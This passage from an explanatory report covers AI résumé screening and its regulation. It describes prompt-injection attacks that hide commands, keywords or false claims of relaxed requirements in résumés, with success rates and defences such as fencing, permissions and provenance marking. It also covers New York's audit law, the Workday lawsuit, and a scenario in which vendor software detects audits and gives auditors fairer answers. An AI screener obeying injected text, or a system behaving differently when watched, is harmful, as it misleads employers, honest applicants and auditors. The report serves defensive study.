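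The 1% figure, reported as a lower bound, could be too high or too low. At 86% precision, about 280 of the 2,030 flags would be false alarms, which would reduce the share to 0.9%. A check of 100 unflagged résumés found nothing, but the true rate among unflagged résumés could still be as high as about 3%, which would bring the overall share close to 4%.

Three general-purpose detectors of prompt injection did much worse than the researchers' own two detectors on a test set of 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained hidden text. PromptArmor found seven of the 100 and PromptGuard found five. DataSentinel found 87, but fewer than 1% of its flags were correct, so it must have flagged nearly every résumé. PromptArmor and PromptGuard look for commands, but most of the hidden text is ordinary professional vocabulary. A hidden list of skills reads like a visible one, so it can be detected only from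 how the page looks. However, the comparison favours the researchers' detectors, because both had already found all 100 cases.

The Star reports that some recruiters automatically reject anyone whose résumé contains hidden text. That would be unfair to some applicants, since about one in seven of the layout detector's flags was a false alarm. According to Kingery, some applicants may also have used a template without knowing it contained hidden text. A recruiter who checks the flagged passage before deciding can at least catch the false alarms.

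### Whether the hidden text works

Zhang and colleagues chose not to test whether hidden text changed any hiring decisions, because doing so could have harmed real applicants. The Star describes a graduate who got one interview from about 60 applications, then six from about 30 after adding hidden prompts, but she may have applied for more suitable jobs the second time.

In a controlled experiment, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, had two models rank ten invented applicants for an IT support job. All ten had the same experience, but one résumé contained an extra line of praise that added no qualifications. DeepSeek-V3.2 moved that applicant up 4.2 places on average, and GPT-4o-mini 0.6. When the line was a command, the gains were 4.1 and 2.4 places respectively. Because applicants can't all move up, the advantage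 shrank as more of them added such a line, and with DeepSeek it almost vanished once about 80% did.

In another test, five applicants had ten years of experience and the other five had five years. Baxi and colleagues conclude that a weaker applicant can occasionally outrank a stronger one, but their results for commands look more serious. With DeepSeek, a command moved a less experienced applicant up 6.5 places on average. If DeepSeek would otherwise rank the five stronger applicants first, the weaker ones would start in eighth place on average, so a rise of that size would put them first or second.

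*AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (Mu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of hidden text, using real LinkedIn profiles and job postings. Hidden keywords, the kind closest to what Zhang and colleagues mostly found in practice, were usually the least effective. In ten of the 12 model configurations, they improved an applicant's rating only 7–23% of the time. Text claiming that the employer had relaxed the job requirements was usually the most effective, with a success rate of 97.5% on GPT-4o mini. On one model, GPT-5 mini, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from about 95% with minimal reasoning to about 20% with high reasoning.

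Mu and colleagues also tried adding a sentence that told the model to reject anyone who tried to cheat. In their main comparison of defences, it reduced the success rate of hidden commands from 31% to 19% but barely affected false claims about the job requirements, which still succeeded 81% of the time. It also lowered the share of honest candidates the model accepted from 46.2% to 33.7%. Adding the sentence and also training the model to recognise foreign instructions blocked more attacks but reduced that share to 26.8%.

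### Separating instructions from applicant text

A simple screener combines the résumé and the employer's instructions in one block of text, so the model has to infer which sentences to follow. A filter can remove suspicious sentences beforehand, but an attacker can reword them to get past it. The employer's software can instead put the résumé in a marked area of the prompt and, outside that area, instruct the model to treat everything inside it as information about the applicant. Unlike filtering, this separation doesn't require anyone to recognise the attack.

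Barach (2026), in *ResumeShield*, compares filtering with separation. The defence has four stages:

1. It keeps only the text that a reader of the page would see.
2. It deletes invisible characters and converts lookalike letters to ordinary ones.
3. It removes phrases that match a list of known ways to address the evaluator.
4. It places the remaining text between two markers, called a fence. It first deletes any copies of the markers from the résumé, so that an applicant can't close the fence early.

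Barach tested the defence on 104 artificial documents, 72 of which contained an attack. Half of the attacks used well-known wordings, and the other half simulated an adaptive attacker, who has read the filter's rules and rewords the attack to avoid them. An attack succeeded if the screener followed it, if the score rose by more than ten points out of 100, or if the verdict rose to the top category, compared with the same résumé without the attack.

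| Defence | Successful attacks, out of 72 |
|---|---|
| None | 72 |
| Removing known phrases only | 44 |
| Keeping visible text only | 24 |
| All three filters, no fence | 12 |
| Fence only | 0 |
| Filters and fence | 0 |

The zeros follow from the design of the test. Barach used a simulated screener, a program that obeys commands outside the fence but never those inside it. Barach acknowledges that a real model would sometimes obey commands inside the fence, but argues that separation should still do better than filtering. That ranking also depends on the program's rule, and filters could be the better defence if a real model often obeyed commands inside the fence.

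The detection results don't depend on the simulated screener. ResumeShield's detector flagged 68 of the 72 attacks and none of the 32 clean documents. With so few clean documents, a false-alarm rate of up to 9% could have gone unnoticed. All four attacks it missed were paraphrased and in visible text.

An attacker can get past the rules about wording by paraphrasing, but past the rules about hidden text only by leaving the text where a recruiter might read it. Barach calls this the concealment dilemma. It deters attackers only if somebody opens the résumé. The current version of ResumeShield also can't process PDFs, the format in which Zhang and colleagues found hidden text.

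### Permissions for employees

Roy and colleagues tested separation on real models and added another source of interference, employees who exceed their authority. Their design uses role-based access control, which assigns permissions to roles instead of individuals. The application around the model checks who has logged in, then gives the model that person's identifier and a list of what each role may do. A recruiter may ask for an assessment or an explanation, while an administrator may also waive a requirement. The model can use the résumé as evidence, but nothing written in it can authorise an action.

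The design also tracks provenance, meaning where each piece of input came from and whether it may give instructions. The application can show provenance to the model by replacing the spaces in untrusted text with a special character, so that "three years of Go" becomes "three^years^of^Go". The model can still read the words, and the marks show throughout that they came from an untrusted source.

The researchers used 56 résumés, four for each of 14 jobs, and removed three required qualifications from half of them. They had an unauthorised user ask four models to drop a required qualification and shortlist the candidate. With only the hiring rule in the prompt, the models complied about 65% of the time. Role-based permissions reduced this to 6%, and adding marks to the user's request reduced it to about 1%.

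A rule that nobody may change anything also reduced compliance to 6%, but it would block legitimate exceptions, such as accepting long experience in place of a degree. The researchers therefore also tested requests from authorised administrators, and three of the four models followed all of them with permissions and marking together. Users who typed an administrator's identifier into their own request seldom succeeded, because the application supplies the real identifier separately. GPT-OSS-120B rejected every unauthorised request and every false claim to be an administrator.

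These permissions are still instructions in a prompt, which a model can fail to follow. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) reports that models may appear to respect access limits and then fail under a more detailed policy. Roy and colleagues therefore rely on the application to enforce permissions for actions that matter. For example, the application could record a waiver only if an administrator has logged in, whatever the model returns. That would stop unauthorised waivers, but not a recruiter who persuades the model to give a friend a higher score.

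### Instructions inside the résumé

Roy and colleagues also placed three kinds of instruction in résumés: demands for a result, false claims that the employer had approved an exception, and requests for a more lenient reading of the evidence. They compared an unprotected prompt with four defences. One was a warning that the résumé is untrusted. The other three combined that warning with delimiters around the résumé, markers in the spaces between its words, or a coded version of the résumé that the model had to decode.

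The paper's introduction reports that compliance fell from about 96% to below 6%, but those figures don't describe all four models. Without protection, three of the four often followed instructions in the résumé. The warning and marking together greatly reduced this in MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The warning alone stopped every attack on GPT-OSS-120B. Nemotron-3-Ultra continued to follow the résumé's instructions even with both the warning and marking.

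Barach's simulation leaves out models that, like Nemotron, follow instructions they find in the applicant's text, so an employer has to test separation on the model it uses.

The researchers in this audit also chose their attacks in advance. They did not test an attacker who keeps changing the text until something works, so the low rates may not hold against such an attacker.

### Reversed decisions and their justifications

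A successful attack usually introduces a fault into the model's explanation. Roy and colleagues compared assessments with and without an attack in 2,191 cases where the original decision was the opposite of what the attacker wanted. The attack reversed 93 decisions, and all 93 had a new fault in the explanation. In one example, the model changed a requirement from "not met" to "met" although the candidate's qualifications were the same. In others, the stated reasons contradicted the decision. When the decision stayed the same, a new fault appeared in only eight of 2,098 cases.

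The result of 93 out of 93 is not very surprising, because a model that reverses a correct decision when neither the qualifications nor the rules have changed has to misstate the evidence, misapply a rule or contradict itself. The finding is still useful because it means that a reviewer who compares the assessment with the résumé has an error to find. Reading the explanation alone may not be enough, since the model sometimes changes the decision and the reasons together.

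The record should list an authorised waiver separately from the assessment of the applicant's qualifications. If the model marks a waived requirement as "met", a later reviewer can't tell whether the applicant had the qualification, received a waiver or benefited from an error.

### False claims, misused authority and the model's default

An applicant can also lie on the résumé. With separation, the model is instructed to treat the résumé as evidence, and that includes a false claim of ten years' experience. Barach excludes such claims from ResumeShield because they require verification. The Markup's *Hiring in an era of fake candidates, real scams and AI slop* (2026) describes one advertisement for a remote job that drew AI-written applications and an impersonator. To expose a false claim, an employer needs outside evidence, such as a reference, a professional register or a work sample.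 The same checks would catch qualifications that an AI tool invented while rewriting an honest applicant's résumé.

Permissions do not prevent misuse by people who hold them. One request in Roy and colleagues' tests told the model to reject a candidate who met every requirement, and the system was supposed to obey if the request came from an administrator. The researchers leave it to the organisation to judge separately whether such an order is legitimate. An employer could require a second person to approve each exception, and compare how often exceptions help or hurt applicants from different groups.

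Controls that block instructions also don't affect the model's own default, because it isn't an instruction. Before testing any attacks, Roy and colleagues measured how well the four models judged 210 artificial résumés. The table shows for how many of the 14 jobs each model judged the résumé less favourably after it lost three required qualifications.

| Model | Yes or no | Rating from 1 to 5 | Score from 0 to 100 |
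|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 5 | 10 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 | 14 | 14 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 2 | 10 | 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11 | 13 | 14 |

Scores out of 100 reflected missing qualifications most reliably, and yes-or-no answers least. Comparing résumés side by side was not a safe alternative, because their order affected the choice. When checking qualifications one at a time, the models noticed between 26% (MiniMax) and 87% (DeepSeek) of missing requirements. Overlooking a missing requirement has the same effect as waiving it without authorisation, even though nobody asked for a waiver.

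The researchers compared résumé scores for US names associated with five ethnic groups and both genders. They found 29 significant differences between groups for Nemotron and none for the other three models. Nemotron's median score for one orthopaedic surgeon's résumé was 78 with names associated with Hispanic men and 85 with names associated with South Asian women.

Honest differences in presentation can also change a screener's choices. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, wrote several versions of each invented candidate's résumé and used an automatic check to exclude any version that changed the evidence of competence. Llama 3.1 8B was the best of the tested models at recognising competence, yet it reversed 29.6% of its choices between two candidates when only the presentation changed. Mistral 7B reversed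 41.4%.

Security controls might change a model's judgments even when no one is trying to steer it. A model may assess qualifications differently when it reads marked text, and Mu and colleagues found that their anti-cheating sentence made a model reject more of the honest candidates. Roy and colleagues tested judgment and resistance to interference separately, and they call testing both on the same configuration an immediate research priority. Until its own system has been tested this way, an employer that adds marking or warnings should repeat its name-swap and validity tests with those controls switched on.

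## New York's audit law and the Workday lawsuit

Employers that test their screening systems can usually keep the results private. In New York City, Local Law 144 requires them to publish bias audits of some hiring and promotion tools. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, describes the law as the first in the world to require this for commercial products. Few employers have published an audit, and vendors have some control over what an audit covers. A lawsuit against Workday, whose software handles hundreds of millions of job applications a year, could uncover records that a published audit omits. No court has yet found that the software discriminates.

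### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers "automated employment decision tools". These use machine learning, statistics or similar methods to produce a score, classification or recommendation that substantially assists or replaces human judgment. The city's rules interpret "substantially" narrowly, so the law covers a tool only if its output is the sole factor in the decision, outweighs every other factor, or overrules a conclusion that people reached on other grounds.

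An employer that uses such a tool must have it independently audited every year and post a summary online. According to N'dure, the employer must also tell candidates about the tool ten business days in advance, and the first fine is $500. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that later fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool gives scores, the auditor bases the ratios on the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.60 and keep using the tool, though the employer might face a disparate impact claim under other laws.

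### What the audit leaves out

The required audit doesn't cover age or disability, although models' later training often put older and disabled applicants at a greater disadvantage. An employer whose model favours women and Black candidates but penalises disabled ones could therefore publish ratios that look reassuring.

The audit also doesn't test validity, so a tool that scores people at random could still get good ratios. And a low ratio may reflect real differences in applicants' qualifications, because the auditor compares groups of applicants rather than matched résumés.

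Comparing groups at the median can also hide a larger gap at the employer's actual cutoff. Suppose two groups of equal size have bell-shaped scores with the same spread, and group B's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower. About 54% of group A and 46% of group B score above the median, so the published ratio is 0.85, which passes the four-fifths rule. If the employer interviews only the top 10% of all applicants, it selects about 11.7% of group A and 8.3% of group B, and the ratio falls to about 0.7, which fails the rule.

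### Few audits and weak enforcement

About two months after the law took effect in July 2023, Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, could find only five companies that had published audit results. *Null Compliance* describes a later, larger search, in which students spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers and asked the employers to correct any errors. Among the 267 employers that had openings in the city at the time, the students found 14 audit reports (5%) and 12 notices to candidates (4%), according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*.

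These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law, because some may not use automated tools and others may have decided that their tools fall outside the narrow definition. An outsider can't tell whether an employer that posts no audit is breaking the law, a problem the researchers call null compliance. Most of the audits they found showed ratios above the four-fifths threshold, but this is weak evidence about the tools in general, because an employer with a bad result has a reason to drop the tool, or to decide that the law doesn't cover it and publish nothing.

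The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's complaint handling and the accuracy of its compliance checks, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff looked at 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

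The department had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing, according to the Comptroller's announcement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. Candidates who receive no notice often don't know a tool screened them, so they have no reason to complain. An employer that ignores the whole law is therefore harder to catch than one that publishes a flawed audit. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

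### What a vendor can choose

The law makes employers responsible for the audit, but a vendor often holds the data and wants a result that helps sell its product.

First, the vendor can choose the data, since the city's rules allow an audit to combine records from several employers. Suppose one employer selects 50% of group A and 35% of group B, and another does the reverse. Each has an impact ratio of 0.70. If each group has the same number of applicants at both employers, the combined selection rate is 42.5% for both groups, and the published ratio is 1.00.

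An audit's result also depends on what it covers. A vendor with several features can submit the one that performs best, or include many job types in which gaps are small. A model can also do well in one question format and badly in another.

Finally, the vendor can describe its product in a way that takes it outside the law. The tool may not count as substantially assisting the decision if a recruiter officially gives its score no more weight than work experience. But the score can influence recruiters more than its official weight suggests. In an experiment by Wilson and colleagues, participants closely followed moderately biased recommendations even though they were free to choose differently.

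A study by four employees of the vendor Eightfold shows how such choices can complicate a favourable result. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) compared Eightfold's scorer, Match Score, with nine general-purpose models. The study used about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs from the company's bias audit data, and gave every model résumés without names or other personal details. A candidate counted as selected if their score was at or above the model's median.

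The accuracy column in this table shows the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen successful candidate above an unsuccessful one. The other columns show the lowest impact ratio for any group.

| Model | Accuracy | Gender | Race | Race and gender combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match Score | 0.85 | 0.933 | 0.957 | 0.906 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.997 | 0.774 | 0.773 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.75 | 0.850 | 0.809 | 0.620 |
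| Claude 3.5 v2 | 0.77 | 0.919 | 0.684 | 0.624 |

No general-purpose model had a race ratio above 0.809, compared with 0.957 for Match Score. This difference is larger than the margins of error, so it probably isn't due to chance. GPT-4o did better than Match Score on gender.

The accuracy result is less convincing. The study counted a candidate as successful if they reached a stage such as an on-site interview, an offer or a hire. If recruiters saw the Match Score before making those decisions, the score influenced the outcomes used to judge it. A model that had no influence on those recruiters would be at a disadvantage.

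GPT-4o's race ratio of 0.774 comes from selecting 59.3% of Native American candidates and 76.6% of Asian candidates. Its rates for Black and white candidates were much closer, at 65.9% and 68.5%. The study didn't adjust these rates for qualifications, so they don't show how much of each gap is bias. Eightfold also wrote the single prompt that every general-purpose model received, and those models are now old. The results are evidence that a specialised scorer can have smaller gaps on its maker's data, but an independent auditor would need to repeat the comparison with other employers' applicants.

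### Fair answers only for the auditor

A dishonest vendor could go further and make its system treat the auditor differently from ordinary applicants. An audit often has a recognisable pattern, such as many nearly identical résumés arriving from one account in an afternoon. Software could detect that pattern and give every version the same score, or send the requests to a fairer model. The auditor would accurately record fair scores while ordinary applicants still got biased ones. The threat model from computer security fits this case well because the vendor is deliberately hiding the bias from the auditor.

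One defence is to disguise the audit by mixing test applications into the normal flow. Another is to rerun a random sample of past applications through the audited system and compare the decisions. If the deployed system would decide 5% of cases differently, 60 such checks would reveal the substitution about 95% of the time, because the chance that all 60 match is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. Language models sometimes give different answers to the same input, so the auditor would first have to measure how often that happens. Somebody with access to the real decisions would also have to supply the sample.

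An auditor who can only send inputs and read outputs has what is called black-box access. Every request costs money, so Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, developed a way to choose requests efficiently. It estimates the difference between two groups in how accurately a model ranks people, using the same measure of accuracy as the Eightfold study:

1. The auditor sends a small starting set of cases and records the model's scores.
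2. The auditor trains two stand-in models that both reproduce those scores closely. One has the largest possible gap between the groups, and the other has the smallest.
3. The two gaps form a range, and its midpoint is the estimate.
4. The auditor sends the cases on which the stand-ins disagree most, then repeats the process until the range is narrow enough.

The range shows how much the answers leave undecided. If a fair stand-in and a very unfair one both fit all the answers so far, the audit has established little.

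The method needed 144 requests to get within 0.02 of the true gap on a hate speech classifier with a large planted gap of about 0.14, while an ordinary sample balanced across groups needed 5,956. The reduction was smaller when GPT-4.1-mini estimated people's professions from biographies, where the method needed 340 requests and the balanced sample needed 1,748. The true gap there was only about 0.02 to 0.045, so an error of 0.02 could be as large as the gap.

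The method also needs the correct answer and the group for every case in its pool of about 50,000, but employers rarely know the correct answer for applicants they rejected. The method estimates the gap for the model that answered the requests, so it offers no protection if the vendor uses another model for real applicants.

### From one applicant to a collective

Derek Mobley sued Workday in February 2023. He is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, and his résumé lists Morehouse College, one of the colleges that Karvonen and Marks used to signal race. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 without getting any. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later.

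The first legal question was whether a software vendor can be liable, since US employment discrimination law mainly covers employers and employment agencies. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first complaint in January 2024 because Mobley had not shown that Workday was an employment agency, but she allowed him to amend it, according to Proskauer. Before ruling on the amended complaint, the court asked whether anyone would be liable if a vendor knowingly sold a service that rejected all graduates of historically Black colleges, Workforce Bulletin reports.

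In July 2024, the US District Court for the Northern District of California let *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024) continue on the theory that Workday acted as its customers' agent. The relevant federal laws define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated the rejection of candidates to Workday. *Can AI Discriminate?* quotes Judge Lin as writing that treating software and human decision-makers differently "would potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era". Under the agency theory, a vendor would not be liable if its software only applied criteria chosen by the employer, as a spreadsheet does.

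The ruling allowed claims of disparate impact by race, age and disability, which do not require proof of intent to discriminate. Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley had not adequately alleged that Workday meant its tools to discriminate.

In May 2025, Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other people can choose to join. The court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 or over who applied through Workday since September 24, 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". An applicant meets that description if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and either the employer received that result or the software rejected the applicant automatically.

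Lin reasoned that the AI system was a single policy common to all these applicants, so the same evidence could show whether it disadvantaged older people. Mobley had to meet only what Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) called a "low bar", and the only direct consequence was that potential members would receive notice of the case.

On June 22, 2026, Lin let claims under California law proceed even for applicants and jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that she had earlier called Workday's contrary argument "odd". She kept a claim that the software screens out disabled people through indirect signs such as gaps in employment. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening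 Tools* (2026) reports that she dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

### The position in December 2026

On September 14, 2026, the plaintiffs asked to extend the case to nationwide classes based on race, sex, age and disability. On November 10, Workday opposed the request and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. A hearing on both requests is set for March 9, 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes Workday's filings, and Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) covers the plaintiffs' request.

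| Disputed point | Plaintiffs' allegation | Workday's reply | Court so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who rejects applicants | Workday's tools take part in the decision | Recruiters and managers at each employer decide | Allegation is plausible, no finding |
| What the tools learn from | Data on employers' existing staff, including past bias | Disputes this, and says its tools look only at qualifications | No finding |
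| Whether there is one common practice | One AI recommendation system | Three features from two companies, set up by each customer | Enough in 2025 to send notice, now under challenge |
| Whether the tools caused harm | They disadvantage several protected groups | No evidence that they even scored most of the people who joined | No finding |

Workday also told Fortune (2025) that its tools are not trained to use or identify race, age or disability, and pointed to two outside accreditations for responsible AI development. In 2026, it said it rigorously tests its products to confirm they do not harm protected groups. If accurate, the statement about training is a good answer to a charge of deliberate discrimination but a weaker one to a disparate impact claim, because a tool that uses only qualifications and work history can still penalise people whose disability caused a career break. Test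 results by group would be more relevant than an accreditation of how the company develops AI.

### What court records can add

A published audit contains a few ratios calculated from selected data. In a lawsuit, each side can demand relevant records from the other, including unfavourable ones. Workday acknowledged in court that it can see which customers have turned on its AI features. With a customer's consent, it can also retrieve the score, from "low" to "strong", that its Candidate Skills Match feature gave an applicant. Its contracts protect applicants' personal data but make an exception for court orders.

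The dispute over the lawsuit's scope shows why a court's power to compel disclosure matters. According to People Matters, Workday argued that HiredScore, a screening product it owns, was separate and should stay outside the collective action, but the court ordered Workday to disclose the customers involved. A vendor choosing the scope of its own audit could have left the product out.

Records from many employers could also support a better test than a list of rejections. Workday says the applicants describe in their statements the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that had not. The objection is reasonable because most job applications end in rejection. A Workday witness testified that the totals for 2024 were more than 356 million applications and 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications.

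If every application had that chance independently, about one person in 2,700 would receive 100 rejections in a row. But one person's applications share the same work history, so they aren't independent, and such streaks are probably more common than that. Mobley's record is a reason to investigate, but it can't show whether software caused the rejections.

A stronger test would measure whether older applicants did worse, relative to younger ones, after employers turned on a feature, and whether the same change occurred at employers that left it off. Even then, employers that chose the feature might differ in other ways. Nobody has presented such a test for age. Workday says the data it handed over do not contain ages and that the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation. Lin suggested in 2025 that graduation years could stand in for ages, though some applicants leave them out.

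Court disclosure is slow, and the public may not see all of it because courts can keep confidential business records sealed. The case is almost four years old, and Workday may have changed its tools since it began. Disclosure can reveal what an audit missed, but it can't replace testing before a tool goes into use.

### One tool for many employers

More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, so bias in a shared feature can affect the same applicant at many of them. Kim and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulation, where applicants lost every interview when all firms used one model. An employer that audits only its own applicants would miss this repetition, because each rejection appears in a different company's records.

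Combining those records makes small gaps easier to detect. Detecting a two-point gap between two groups of equal size takes roughly 20,000 applications. Workday's platform received about that many every half hour in 2024, although its AI features scored only some of them. A vendor can therefore monitor its tools far more precisely than most of its customers can, if it has group data and each employer's results as well as the combined figure.

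Workday argues that a single case is unworkable because each employer chooses which features to turn on and how to configure them. Lin answered in 2025 that a common policy can have a measurable overall effect even if some employers show none. Better evidence could change that assessment if it showed that the features behave very differently at each employer. One average would then describe them poorly, and the remedy might also have to differ between employers.

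Holding vendors liable would not necessarily free their customers from liability. A Connecticut law in effect since October 1, 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to Mills. Employers there remain responsible for a tool's results, even though they may be unable to inspect the tool.

If Lin breaks up the collective, the people who joined would have to pursue their age claims individually. Each could point to their own rejections but would still need data on thousands of other applicants to show a small bias in the software.

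## Rules for bank models in the United States and high-risk systems in the European Union

US bank supervisors and EU lawmakers have set out what an operator should check before and during a system's use, whereas courts usually examine a biased system only after it has rejected people. The US guidance is not binding and excludes generative AI. The EU's AI Act imposes legal duties, but the builder of a hiring system may be unable to get some of the information it needs to meet them. A 2026 change to US credit law makes unintended bias harder to challenge.

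### How a bank checks a model

Banks call this work model risk management. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced their 2011 guidance on it. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), is known as SR 26-2.

Suppose a bank builds a model to estimate whether borrowers will repay car loans. It records the model in an inventory, with enough information for staff to understand the risks. Validators then examine the model, normally before its first use. They need relevant expertise, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to get changes made. They assess the model's design and assumptions, and compare its predictions with what borrowers did, a check called outcomes analysis.

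Once a model is in use, the bank watches for changes in customers, products or markets, and adjusts or rebuilds the model if its performance declines. The bank also limits what staff may use the model for, so extending a car-loan model to mortgages would call for further analysis. Banks normally validate a model before using it, but a bank with an urgent need can use it sooner if it adds controls such as closer monitoring. The same principles apply to a vendor's model, even if the vendor withholds the code and data.

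Outcomes analysis can miss a model's errors for individual groups if the bank checks only the total. Suppose the model predicts that 5% of borrowers will fail to repay in each of two groups of 1,000, but 30 people in group A and 70 in group B fail to repay. The total is 100, as predicted, but the model has overestimated the risk in group A and underestimated it in group B. If the loans are independent and the 5% prediction is right for both groups, each group's count would usually fall within about 14 of the expected 50 (twice the square root of 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), so a difference of 20 needs an explanation.

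### What the 2026 guidance changed

The agencies kept the main elements of the 2011 guidance, including independent challenge, outcomes analysis and monitoring, but narrowed its reach. They expect the new version to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for departing from it, but they can still act on violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor model management.

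The agencies also limited the definition of model risk to the potential for adverse *financial* consequences. The 2011 definition covered any adverse consequences from decisions based on wrong or misused model outputs. A racial gap can cost a bank money through lost business or lawsuits, but validators who follow the new definition have less reason to look for a gap that costs it little. The guidance's sections on validation and monitoring don't mention discrimination or attackers. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC also announced the withdrawal of its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, which had an appendix on compliance.

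A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI from its scope because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance covers a conventional credit score but not a language model that approves mortgages, like those Bowen and colleagues tested. If a bank used a language model to read pay slips and pass the income figure to a conventional score, the guidance would cover the score but not the language model, even though an error in the figure would affect the decision.

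The agencies let each bank use its own risk management to choose controls for tools outside the guidance's scope. Better Markets (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, wants the agencies to reverse the exclusion because it leaves banks to govern their least-understood systems themselves. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* makes a similar complaint. Reversing the exclusion would have limited effect, however, because the guidance doesn't bind banks even on the models it covers.

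In April, the agencies promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". They do not appear to have published it by early December 2026. They have also proposed guidance on risks from outside suppliers, which could affect how banks check vendors' models. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026) gives the public more time to respond.

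The OCC partly filled the gap on November 4 with a framework for its own examiners, announced in its *Super Intelligence* (2026). Following an executive order, the OCC uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, and it includes credit decisions among the uses that examiners may review. It suggests that banks classify a system by the possible consequences of failure, how much the system does on its own and how closely people oversee it. A simple program that can start payments may therefore need stricter controls than an advanced model that only drafts internal text. The framework sets no enforceable standards, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

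State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group has published questions and risk tiers that examiners may use to inspect AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). Federal agencies left agentic AI out of their guidance, and state attorneys general want Congress to take the opposite approach (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

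### Reasons for refusing credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and Regulation B, which implements it, require a US lender that refuses an application to give the applicant the specific, principal reasons. Saying "your score was too low" is not enough. Better Markets argues that regulators should enforce this duty and reject the claim that a model's complexity excuses a lender from it.

With a simple scorecard, the reasons come from the calculation itself. Suppose an applicant receives 20 of 60 possible points for payment history, 10 of 40 for existing debt and 45 of 50 for income. The applicant lost 40 points on payment history, 30 on debt and five on income, so payment history and debt are the principal reasons.

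A language model can write a clearer refusal notice than most scorecards produce, but its explanation may not describe what determined the decision. Agarwal and colleagues found this problem with mortgages, and Karvonen and Marks found it with résumés. A lender that copied such an explanation into a notice could give an applicant a specific but false reason.

A lender can test a stated reason by changing the relevant fact. If the stated reason is a debt-to-income ratio of 48%, but the model still rejects the same application with a ratio of 30%, the ratio was not the only obstacle and may not have been the main one. If the model approves the original application under a different name, the refusal notice left out a reason that the law forbids. Repeating the test on many refusals would show how often the stated reasons fail it, but could not prove that any particular notice was complete.

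A lender could avoid much of the problem by using the language model only to extract figures from documents and leaving the decision to a scorecard. The reasons for the decision would then come from the scorecard's calculation, provided somebody had checked the figures.

Better Markets complains that the OCC's November framework does not address models that reject creditworthy applicants without a clear reason, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). The group wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI. Morrison Foerster notes that the framework acknowledges that AI can make outcomes harder to explain and leaves banks' legal obligations unchanged. Neither point amounts to an instruction for examiners to test whether the explanations are true.

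### Disparate impact under Regulation B

A lender can give an accurate reason for denying credit even when the rule behind it is unfair. It might truthfully tell an applicant that she has moved too often, when frequent moves are more common in one ethnic group and predict little about repayment. From 1977, Regulation B allowed challenges to such rules under an "effects test". A neutral practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group could be unlawful unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet in a less harmful way.

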